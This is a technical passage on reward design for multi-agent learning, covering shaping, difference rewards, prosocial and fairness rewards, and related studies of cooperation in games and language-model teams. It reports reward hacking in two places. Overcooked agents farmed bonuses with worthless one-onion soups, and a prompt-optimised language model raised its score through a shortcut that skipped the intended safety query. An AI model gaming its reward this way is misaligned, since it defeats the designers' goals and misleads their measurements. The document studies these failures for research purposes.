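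Another set of agents, given a bonus without the potential-based form, learned to fail the match. They received 10 points for entering the risky route and 30 for the failed match, with nothing taken back later, so the failed match was worth 30 points in total and a successful match 20. Grześ shows that a potential can have the same effect if it breaks the condition on final states. In a version of the game that stops after two moves, a large enough potential on the failed match makes that outcome an equilibrium.

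Shaping cannot favour either action in the stag hunt's original form, where each hunter makes a single choice, because the potential adds the same amount to hunting stag and hunting hare, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. To favour one, the designer needs states between the choice and the catch, such as a path into the forest. The effect of shaping also depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning is affected because it updates its values before an episode is over, when later shaping terms have yet to cancel the earlier ones. A policy-gradient learner that waits for the whole return makes the same average update as it would without shaping, although individual updates may be more or less noisy.

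A good potential approximates the return an agent can expect from each state. With one agent, that return has a single best value, but with several it depends on which equilibrium they end up playing. The designer therefore has to decide which equilibrium to aim for before setting the potentials.

In Cleanup, a designer might set every agent's potential to the number of clean cells in the river. Every agent then gains about 1 point of reward when a piece of waste is removed and loses about 1 point when a new piece appears. At the end of the episode, each agent's reward falls by whatever potential is left. This shaping could help agents discover that cleaning leads to apples. It would not make cleaning worthwhile for an agent while others were willing to do it, because the cleaner and the free-rider receive the same total from the shaping over the episode. A flat bonus for each piece of waste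 cleared would give the cleaner more reward, so it could also lead agents to clean when they should be picking apples.

### Team reward and credit assignment

In many systems, only one result matters, such as the number of parcels a group of robots delivers. The obvious training reward for every agent is that result. This removes any conflict of interest, but each agent's reward then depends on what all the others did, which makes it hard to learn from.

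Suppose that early in training, each of 100 agents chooses at random whether to add 1 point to the team's result. An agent has to detect its own 1-point effect while the choices of the other 99 make the result vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Working out which agent's actions produced a shared result is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as the team grows.

A learner that happens to be idle when the team succeeds receives the full reward, and the update makes idling more likely. This effect averages out over many episodes, but in the meantime an agent may stop working, and the others may learn to manage without it. This free-riding is a learning error. But if working is penalised and the agent receives only part of what its work produces, free-riding can be its best policy, and more training will not correct it.

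Some algorithms assign credit to individual agents during learning without changing the reward. COMA, for example, estimates how much better the team did with an agent's action than it would have done with the agent's other options. The designer can instead build this comparison into the reward.

### Difference rewards

The difference reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent's contribution. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, cite work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer from 2002 for the idea. If G is the team's result, a is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the others, and c is a default action such as doing nothing, then

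Dᵢ = G(a, a₋ᵢ) − G(c, a₋ᵢ).

The agent's own action a does not appear in the second term. If the agent switches from a to b while the others stay as they are, the second term cancels:

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b, a₋ᵢ) − G(a, a₋ᵢ).

When an agent changes its action, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the team's reward, as it would under the shared reward, so the equilibria are the same. In the example with 100 agents, an agent now receives 1 if it contributes and 0 if it does not, and its reward no longer varies with what the other 99 do.

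In a smaller example of the subtraction, three agents each work or stay idle, and the team earns 10 if at least two work. The default action is staying idle.

| Agents working | Shared reward, for each agent | Difference reward for a worker | Difference reward for an idler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | – |

When two of the three agents work, the team would earn nothing if either of them stopped, so each worker gets 10. The idle agent gets 0, whereas the shared reward would have given it 10. When all three work, any one of them could stop without reducing the team's reward, so each gets 0 even though the team earns 10.

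The difference reward has the same equilibria as the shared reward: exactly two agents working, all three working, or none working. The last is the worst result for the team, and it remains an equilibrium because an agent that starts working alone still earns nothing. The difference reward does make the signal clearer. If the other two agents each work half the time, working raises an agent's average reward by 5 points under either scheme, from 2.5 to 7.5 under the shared reward and from 0 to 5 under the difference reward. Under the difference reward, however, an idle agent always receives exactly 0.

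The zeros in the bottom row correctly show that the third worker is unnecessary, and if working carries any penalty, one agent should stop. But all three agents receive a zero at the same time, and if two stop together, the team earns nothing.

Difference rewards also do not add up to what the team earned. They total 20 when two agents work and 0 when three do. They are harder to compute than a shared reward, because someone has to know or simulate what the team would have earned otherwise. Devlin and Kudenko make a related point in favour of potentials, which require neither the reward function nor the other agents' actions.

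A difference reward leaves the equilibria the same as in the game where every agent receives the team's result. In a social dilemma, however, the agents start with separate rewards. Suppose a designer trains each player of the prisoner's dilemma on a difference reward, with the pair's total as G and defecting as the default. Cooperating then earns 3 − 2q, which is at least 1 point, and defecting earns 0. Cooperating is now the better choice because the players are rewarded for the pair's total, a prosocial reward that would have had the same effect without the subtraction.

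### Difference rewards in long tasks

In a task with many steps, the designer usually computes a difference reward at each step by taking the team's reward and subtracting what it would have been if the agent had taken the default action. Although the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's current action, it depends on the state, which the agent's earlier actions helped to bring about. Over a whole episode, the agent's policy therefore affects the subtracted terms, and the proof, which assumes that it does not, no longer holds.

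A difference reward computed at each step fails in Cleanup because it gives an agent no credit for cleaning the river. Suppose the team's reward at each step is the number of apples all the agents eat. When an agent cleans the river, nobody eats more apples at that step, so its difference reward is 0. When apples grow later and the others eat them, replacing the cleaner's action at that step would not take those apples away, so its difference reward is 0 again. An agent that eats an apple gets 1, since without its action the team would have eaten one fewer. The difference reward at each step is therefore the number of apples the agent itself eats, which is the selfish reward the game started with.

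The exact version compares whole episodes. It subtracts the return the team would have had if the agent had done nothing throughout the episode and the other agents had followed the same policies. This term does not depend on the agent's policy, so the guarantee holds again. This requires at least one additional simulated episode for each agent, and usually several, because chance events make a single comparison unreliable. Intermediate schemes replay only the part of the episode that follows a particular choice.

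### Rewards for cooking, written by language models

Most shaping in practice consists of hand-written bonuses for useful events. People use these bonuses because they often work, without proving anything about them. Urgun and Gungor studied how they go wrong in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game that researchers often use to test coordination. They also tested whether a language model could repair the bonuses.

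In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two chefs. One must pass ingredients and dishes across it, and the other cooks. The chefs earn points only for a soup with three onions, and they share its 20 points equally. Agents trained on this reward alone never earned a point, because they almost never complete such a long chain of actions by chance. The game's built-in bonuses give a chef 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish when it is useful and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

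These bonuses failed as well. Agents trained on them scored an average of 0.4 points per episode. They had learned to make soups with one onion, which also count as cooked and earn 5 points when picked up, even though no customer wants them. In 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

When the researchers divided the same bonuses equally between the two chefs, leaving the pair's total for each event unchanged, the average score was 65.6. The division of points also affected the score under the best reward that the language model later wrote, which gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 when an ingredient was put in the pot. When all 6 points went to the cook, the score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and the number of useful ingredients placed per episode fell from 13.8 to 2.1.

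Overcooked is not a social dilemma, since the chefs split every sale and neither gains by letting the other down. The bonuses alone gave one chef nothing to learn from. This depends on the learning algorithm. Urgun and Gungor trained each agent on its own reward, but if an algorithm adds all the rewards into one team signal, that signal is the same under both divisions.

For the repairs, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote rewards as short programs. It used a diagnostic tool that replayed recorded moments of the game twice, once with a chef acting and once with that chef standing still, and compared the rewards. This showed whether a reward favoured, for example, collecting a worthless soup. The model revised the program, tried it in short training runs and submitted it for full training. The researchers chose among the candidates by the score in the game itself, so that a program would not be selected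 just for giving large bonuses.

The table compares this method with four others on two Overcooked layouts and a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same food together. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Training reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written shaping | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
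| Written by the model from training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Written by the model with tools for research | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| The same, with the diagnostic tool | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The diagnostic tool scored highest in every case, but some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. In Forced Coordination, the interval for its gain over hand-written bonuses runs from −8.8 to 50.3 points. With twice as much training, it scored 168.0, compared with 163.1 for the model working from training statistics. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, with one language model and always with two agents, and they had to design the diagnostics separately for each game.

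Removing the incentive for bad behaviour was not enough to produce good behaviour. When the model's first attempt penalised worthless soups, the agents stopped making them and then made nothing at all. In a development run, the score rose to 110.7 only when a revised program also gave the supplier a share of the credit for ingredients.

The hand-written shaping in the foraging game is different because it is potential-based. It rewards an agent for getting closer to the nearest food. Agents learned faster with it than with the task reward alone but ended at about the same level, as the theory would suggest. Shaping that preserves the equilibria can still guide agents poorly, however. The diagnostic tool showed that an agent earned reward for approaching its own nearest food even when this took the pair further from any food they could reach together.

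In another line of work, each agent learns its own shaping reward while it trains. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, reports that this did no better than fixed bonuses and much worse than training with a shared view of the whole environment. The paper tests only one environment, in which three agents try to cover three landmarks, with three random seeds, which is too little evidence for the general claim in its title. The shared-view method earned by far the best reward, 1.92 compared with about −24 and −23, but covered the fewest landmarks, 0.27 of 3 compared with 0.89 and 0.96. The task's own reward consists of penalties for distance and collisions and can't be positive, so the 1.92 must include some of the added bonuses.

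### Moral hazard in teams of language models

Economists call it moral hazard when people put in too little effort because others cannot see the effort and receive most of its benefit. In Bengt Holmström's model of teams, a member's effort benefits the team if it adds more to the joint result than it costs. The member gets only a share α of the result, so the effort benefits the member only if α times the addition exceeds the cost. Effort that meets the first condition but not the second benefits the team but leaves the member worse off.

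Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this model into a text game. Each of two agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query that deducts k points, normally 0.10, from its own score. An agent that makes a query also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points by answering a simple question of its own. After a query, it can post a warning for its partner. A correct final choice earns an agent 0.15 points, and if both choose correctly, each receives another 0.50.

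The unsafe option usually looks best, so an agent without a warning tends to pick it. The payoffs below are based on that assumption.

| | Other queries | Other answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Answer own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, because an agent does best by querying if its partner queries and by answering its own question if its partner does that. If the penalty for a query rises above 0.15, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gets a higher reward by leaving the work to the other, whatever the other does. Above 0.30, two agents that both query do worse than two that don't.

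Malenfant tested fourteen open-weight models and four frontier models without training them on the game. At the normal cost, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always made the query and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 77.8% of episodes, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2% and Claude Fable 5 in none. No open-weight model scored above 27.3%, but several failed because they could not follow the required format, so a low score does not always mean that a model refused to cooperate.

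GPT-5.6 Sol made the query in 98.9% of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. It still cooperated most of the time at costs where each agent would gain by defecting, and mostly stopped near the cost at which cooperation is no longer worthwhile for the pair. Fable 5 had mostly stopped by a cost of 0.15, where it made the query in 5.6% of cases.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the agent's share of the reward. Each model made 3,015 decisions with scripted partners that always did their part. The query cost and the agent's share α of the team reward varied, while the team's total reward stayed the same. With these payoffs, a query raises the agent's net payoff when α is greater than 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly at this threshold, with an average error of 0.013 in α. It never queried just below the threshold and always queried just above it. Claude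 Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also followed the threshold closely.

Fable 5 answered all the questions about the payoffs correctly, yet made the query in 97.9% of the decisions in which this lowered its own reward. Claude Opus 4.8 made it in 46.3% of such decisions. In some of their written explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and said that keeping the partner from an unsafe choice mattered more. Fable 5 had rarely made queries in the full game, so its behaviour in either setting alone does not show how cooperative it is.

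The threshold also limits what sharing can achieve. The shares of two agents add up to 1, so both can be above 0.35 + k only if k is below 0.15. If k is higher, any division leaves at least one agent with a reason to defect. A firm that divides its earnings among its staff faces this constraint, but a designer of training rewards does not, because the rewards need not add up to the value of the result. In the example with three agents, the difference reward gives out 20 points for a result worth 10, so each pivotal worker receives the full value of its work.

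Rewarding the team's result can also fail because agents can raise their score without cooperating. Malenfant used a program called GEPA to have each model revise its own prompt to raise the game's score. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. It had found that the best-looking option was always the unsafe one, so it chose the next best, and the agents no longer needed one another. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of appearance, success with these prompts fell to 12.5%, and when the worst-looking option was unsafe, success fell to zero. Without the optimised prompts, the model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of episodes, respectively, under the same changes.

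Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, applies the logic of a difference reward to information. It builds sets of episodes that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can succeed in all of them. It then replays each episode with and without the query, through the warning and the partner's final choice, and takes the difference in score between the query and the best alternative. The query earns credit only if it helps in every version. Because the replay includes everything that follows from the query, the agent that made the query gets credit for a later benefit to its partner, which a comparison at a single step would miss.

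Malenfant optimised prompts for five models in this way, three times each. The resulting agents kept making queries regardless of which option was unsafe, and Muse Spark and Claude Opus almost always made a query and then chose the safe option. The three smaller open-weight models also learned to make queries, but often did not act on the warnings they received.

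## Rewards that count what happens to others

A training reward that also counts how cooperation benefits the partner changes agents' best replies, so it can make cooperation an equilibrium in games where it otherwise would not be. Potential-based shaping cannot do this because it leaves every agent's best replies unchanged.

### The prosocial reward in the prisoner's dilemma

A prosocial reward gives some weight w to the other agent's reward:

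training reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × other's reward

At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it maximises the pair's total, and at 1 it ignores its own reward. With w = 0.3 for both players, the prisoner's dilemma used so far has these training rewards:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

An agent still does best to defect against a cooperator, but it now does best to cooperate with a defector, because cooperating gives it a reward of 1.5 and defecting gives it 1.

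The thresholds follow from two quantities given earlier. Against a partner that cooperates with probability q, cooperating costs an agent 1 + q points and brings its partner 4 − q. The gain in training reward from cooperating is therefore

w(4 − q) − (1 − w)(1 + q) = 5w − (1 + q).

If w is below 0.2, this is negative for every q, so defection is better whatever the partner does. If w is above 0.4, it is positive for every q, so cooperation is always better. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the best reply is to do the opposite of the partner.

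Two learners in this middle range tend to settle into opposite behaviours. At w = 0.3 the gain from cooperating is 0.5 − q, so if one agent cooperates more than half the time, its partner learns to cooperate less, which gives the first agent a reason to cooperate even more. Eventually one always cooperates and the other always defects. The collective return is then 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. A designer who raised w step by step and watched only the collective return would see most of the improvement at a weight where the defector receives the entire return.

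### Less trust needed in the stag hunt

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, and a prosocial reward makes it easier to reach. Suppose an agent maximises the sum of both agents' rewards and its partner hunts stag with probability p. If the agent hunts stag, the pair gets 8 points with probability p and 3 otherwise, or 3 + 5p on average. If it hunts hare, the pair gets 3 with probability p and 6 otherwise, or 6 − 3p on average. Hunting stag is therefore better for this agent when p is above 3/8, but for a selfish agent only when p is above 3/4.

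Agents that start by choosing at random have p = 1/2, so if each maximises the sum, they learn to hunt stag instead of hare. For other weights, the required probability is 3(1 − w)/4, so agents that start at random learn to hunt stag when w is above one third. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1, because an agent that is sure its partner will hunt hare does worse by hunting stag.

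In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that raising either player's weight enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting stag. They also proved that beyond some weight, one prosocial agent is enough. This weight is below 1 only if a hare hunter earns more when its partner hunts stag than when its partner also hunts hare. With the payoffs used here, a hare hunter always gets 3, so the weight is 1.

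In their experiments, policy-gradient learners played a stag hunt that paid each agent 2 points for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare, the safe option, with a varying penalty for hunting stag alone. Making one agent prosocial (w = 0.5) helped almost as much as making both prosocial. An agent can therefore earn more environment reward when its training reward also counts the other agent's reward. But one prosocial agent is not always enough. In the stag hunt above, when both agents start at random, hunting stag rather than hare loses the selfish agent 1 point on average and gains the prosocial agent only half a point of training reward. The selfish agent learns to avoid stag faster than the prosocial one learns to hunt it, so both end up hunting hare.

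The benefit also depended on who interacted with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action for all its neighbours. When the only links were between one central agent and the other four, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent was linked to every other, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

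Prosocial rewards failed in a game where five agents each chose an effort level and the lowest effort determined what everyone received. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high. An agent's extra effort benefits nobody if any other agent does less, so giving weight to others' rewards provides no reason to make that effort.

The researchers also tried grid games with neural networks. In one, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped, because agents playing at random often picked mature plants and the partner soon learned that waiting earned more points. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent. An exploring agent usually met the stag alone and lost points, so even a prosocial agent learned to avoid it, and making just one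 agent prosocial made little difference.

### The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma

Since some weight on others' rewards can resolve a dilemma, it is natural to ask how little is enough. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, treat this as a question about contracts. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

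s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

They define a game's self-interest level as the largest share s of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperation is the better choice whatever the others do. With two players, s equals 1 − w, so the prisoner's dilemma above has a level of 0.6. Their own version, which pays 4, 3, 1 and 0, has a level of 0.75. Defecting in that version gains exactly 1 point against either kind of partner, so there is no middle range of weights.

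The level falls quickly as groups grow. Suppose cooperating costs an agent d and brings the others c in total. By cooperating, the agent gives up s × d of its own reward and receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) × c from the others. Cooperation is worthwhile when

s < c / (c + d(n − 1)).

With c = 3 and d = 1, two agents can keep 75% of their rewards, five can keep 43%, ten 25% and a hundred 3%. The share falls as the group grows because each of the other agents receives a tiny part of the benefit and passes on a tiny part of that.

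This decline depends on whose cooperation benefits whom. If the agents form a ring in which each one's cooperation helps only one neighbour, sharing with the whole group gives away more reward than necessary. When each agent shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation it depends on, it can keep 75% of its reward however large the ring is. Willis and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the pattern that transfers the least reward in any game of this type, though the time it takes roughly triples with each extra player.

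Equal sharing does not resolve every game. In the stag hunt above, hunting stag alone lowers the pair's total from 6 to 3, so even an agent that maximises the total should not do it. Willis and colleagues leave such games out of their definition of a social dilemma. Equal sharing also fails when the best result needs some agents to cooperate and others to defect, because it treats all agents alike and doesn't determine which should defect. In a three-player example from Willis and colleagues, unequal transfers solve this if the players agree beforehand on who defects, but each player can then keep at most 3/11 of its own reward.

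A contract moves real reward from one agent to another, so it requires enforcement and a currency that all the players value equally. The players must also be willing to sign, and in the game of chicken, a player that expects its partner to give way has no reason to. A designer who controls every agent's training reward can avoid these problems by adding part of the others' reward to each agent's own, without taking anything from the others.

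The formula requires a table of payoffs, which games such as Cleanup do not have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated the level by training agents. They first trained the agents selfishly, then gradually reduced the share of its reward that each agent kept and looked for the point where the collective return stopped improving. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder because the agents have to unlearn defection.

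In one game with seven agents, the collective return averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Sharing more brought no further gain. At 29%, an agent still weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as that of any one other agent. The estimate is rough because it rests on five training runs and each stage started from the policies of the one before. Agents that shared more had therefore also trained longer, which could account for part of the improvement.

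### Envy and guilt

A prosocial agent counts a point for its partner as good whoever is ahead. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different model, in which people dislike unequal results. For two players, the reward is

own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

The α term penalises an agent for receiving less reward than others, and the β term penalises it for receiving more. Hughes and colleagues loosely describe these as envy and guilt.

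In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector now gets 5 − 5β and a lone cooperator gets −5α. If β is above 0.4, an agent does better to cooperate with a cooperator, but it still does better to defect against a defector, which gives it 1 instead of −5α. Strong enough guilt therefore removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but leaves the incentive to avoid being exploited (fear), which turns the game into a kind of stag hunt. Envy makes being exploited worse. In a single round, inequity aversion can make mutual cooperation stable but can't rule out mutual defection, whereas a prosocial weight above 0.4 does rule it out.

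To use the model in Cleanup and Harvest, Hughes and colleagues had to deal with rewards that arrive at different times. An agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead for one step, which says little about fairness. They compared running totals instead, in which each agent's earlier rewards fade gradually:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here λ and the discount factor γ together set how fast the total fades. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β is not comparable with the much higher 0.4, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and adds to the penalty at each one.

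The guilt and envy terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term reached a high collective return, with two of them cleaning consistently. An agent that is ahead soon learns by trial and error that it can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, which makes more apples for the others. The envy term did not help in Cleanup, because fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

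In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. The agents described earlier that kept the apples growing by fining over-pickers were envious, and one in a group of five was enough. In both games, delaying the guilt or envy penalty removed its benefit. A gap in rewards opens as soon as one agent takes more, whereas the damage from selfish behaviour comes late and is hard to trace to its cause.

A smaller experiment showed that envy is not a form of concern for others. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent had a button that removed the richer one's uncollected apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. In a similar game, guilty agents gave away apples from their own supply.

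### Social value orientation and mixed populations

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a training reward. They express a division of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

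The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|,

where k sets the strength of the preference.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while targets in mixed populations varied around an average. The table gives the collective return and equality, where 1 means all agents received the same reward.

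| Population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target did little better than selfish ones, probably because equal rewards meet the target even when they are all low. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection meets it just as well as mutual cooperation.

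The uniform altruists earned high returns but divided them very unequally. Each agent's target favoured rewards for the others, but the group could earn rewards only if some agents collected them. Most agents worked, while a few specialised in eating apples, contrary to their target.

In a mixed population with an average target of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left the last apple in a patch more often. They also set off to clean while apples were still in view.

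McKee and colleagues credit the good results to diversity, but their experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference. A wider spread of targets was associated with better results in Harvest when the average was high, but in Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their largest lead, the effect of spread was not statistically significant. The mixed populations may have led in Cleanup only because 75° is a better target than 90°.

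### Combining altruism with fairness

A prosocial reward can favour the same lopsided division of labour. An agent with w = 0.7 would rather see its partner get 100 points and itself none, which it values at 70, than have both get 50. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries to prevent this by combining the two kinds of preference in one formula:

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

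The number a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls how much the agent dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary prosocial reward with w = 1 − a. With the settings chosen for Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, an agent values an outcome at 50 if it and its partner get 50 points each, at about 17 if its partner gets all 100, and at only 0.2 if it gets all 100 itself. The formula uses expected future returns rather than past rewards, so agents respond to the inequality their actions are likely to cause.

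The experiment used two agents in a version of Cleanup whose cleaning beam fails half the time. Each method had ten training runs.

| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Collective return per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Own reward only | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

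Agents trained on the average reward always split into one cleaner and one free-rider. The average reward gives the free-rider a reason to help, but once its partner has learned to clean, a second cleaner adds little reward at first. With the normal beam, the combined reward led both agents to clean in 6 runs of 10, compared with 3 for inequity aversion.

This paper appeared online in 2026, but its text carries a 2022 conference reference, and it compares the method only with older ones. The researchers tuned a and ρ for each game, and the comparison in Harvest used a single random seed. The combined reward also has the same limits as fairness terms. In the prisoner's dilemma with the settings above, cooperating with a defector gives a reward of 0.84 and defecting gives 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

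### Moral rewards for language models

Language models can be trained with the same kinds of reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The model played against either a program that copied the model's last move or another model that was learning at the same time.

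In one study, researchers wrote moral values directly into a model's reward instead of inferring them from people's preferences between answers. A utilitarian reward gave the model the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological reward, which depends on the act rather than its result, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. They compared both with a reward for the model's own payoff.

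The utilitarian reward favours cooperating even with a partner that always defects, because cooperating gives the pair 4 points and defecting gives it 2. The deontological rule does not apply in that case, so the model is free to defect.

Some of the strategies the models learned carried over to other matrix games. This transfer is modest, because the new games also had two players and two actions, like the game used in training. It shows that the models did more than memorise an answer to one payoff table, but not that they would apply the same values in a negotiation or a shared coding task. The models are also far smaller than those in wide use in 2026.

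*MoralReason* (2025) tested moral rewards outside games. It reports that 150 steps of reinforcement learning moved a language model towards utilitarian or deontological choices, depending on the reward, in cases it had not seen before. A reward for virtue ethics brought no improvement, apparently because the original model already leaned towards virtue ethics and had little left to learn from the reward.

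A formula for moral preferences can also guide training without serving as a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used such formulas to calculate the best choices for a selfish player and a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The moral player follows a model from economics called *homo moralis*, which gives some weight κ to the payoff the player would get if everyone acted as it does. In the single-round dilemma used above, the gain from cooperating would be

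2κ − (1 − κ)(1 + q),

so cooperation is the better choice against any partner when κ is above one half.

### Objections and replies

Most of these rewards are calculated from the other agents' rewards, which are unavailable in many real systems. Firms that train their own agents, for example, may keep those rewards private. A designer who trains all the agents in a simulator has access to every agent's reward, and depending on the method, the finished policy may no longer need this information. The agents that Hughes and colleagues trained observed running totals of everyone's rewards as they played, so they would still need those totals once deployed.

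Other rewards avoid the problem. The deontological rule needs only the partner's last move, and the *homo moralis* formula needs only the agent's own payoffs. But someone has to define what counts as defecting. This is easy in a matrix game and much harder in Cleanup, where the same walk to the orchard may be free-riding or taking a fair turn to eat.

Adding rewards together also assumes that a point means the same for each agent. If the partner's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma are recorded in units that make every number ten times larger, cooperation becomes the better choice against any partner at a weight of about 0.06 instead of 0.4. If the numbers are ten times smaller, the weight has to be about 0.87. A common scale is a reasonable assumption when every agent collects the same apples. Where tasks differ, a designer can rescale the rewards to the same range, but that means deciding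 how much each agent's gains matter, which can't be determined from the data.

The most serious practical objection is that a prosocial agent is easy to exploit. With w above 0.4, it keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, and receives 0 points when it could have had 1. Even at w = 0.3, its best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues found a similar weakness in guilty agents, which sustained cooperation in Cleanup only when they made up most of the group. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral constraints made language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

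One reply is that exploitation does not arise if the designer trains all the agents together and they never meet others. If they meet strangers, a cap on the weight on others' reward limits the damage. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend a weight of at most 0.5, since the agent then gives up its own reward only when doing so raises the total. They also advise a selfish reward if the partner is unlikely to adapt, because a prosocial agent benefits from setting an example only when the partner learns from it. A rule like the deontological one goes further, since it stops protecting a partner that defects.

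A binding transfer also protects the cooperator. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma must give the other 40% of what it earns, a lone cooperator receives 2 of the defector's 5 points, which is more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. By contrast, a prosocial training reward counts the partner's points in the agent's reward but gives the agent none of them in the game. Agents can also make such transfers during play, as gifts, if the environment allows it.

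## Rewards and punishments given by other agents

A contract obliges agents to share their rewards, but agents can also choose to reward each other during play. With peer approval, each agent can add to or subtract from another agent's training reward, either through extra actions or through a separate channel. The designer then does not have to decide which behaviour deserves reward, because the agents that benefit from a behaviour can reward it themselves. However, the designer still has to give them a reason to do so.

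### Buying cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose one player promises its partner x points for cooperating. If the first player cooperates, the partner gets 3 + x by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the first player defects, the partner gets x by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any payment above 2 points therefore makes cooperating better for the partner in both cases. A fine of more than 2 points for defecting works equally well. It can also take less to maintain, since a fine that deters defection is rarely imposed, while a payment continues for as long as the partner cooperates.

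If both players promise 2.5 points, the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

When both players cooperate, the promised payments cancel out and each player keeps its original 3 points. But the promises make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

If only one player promises to pay for cooperation, the other cooperates whatever the first player does. The paying player then gets 2.5 points by defecting and only 0.5 by cooperating, so it defects, and each player ends up with 2.5 points.

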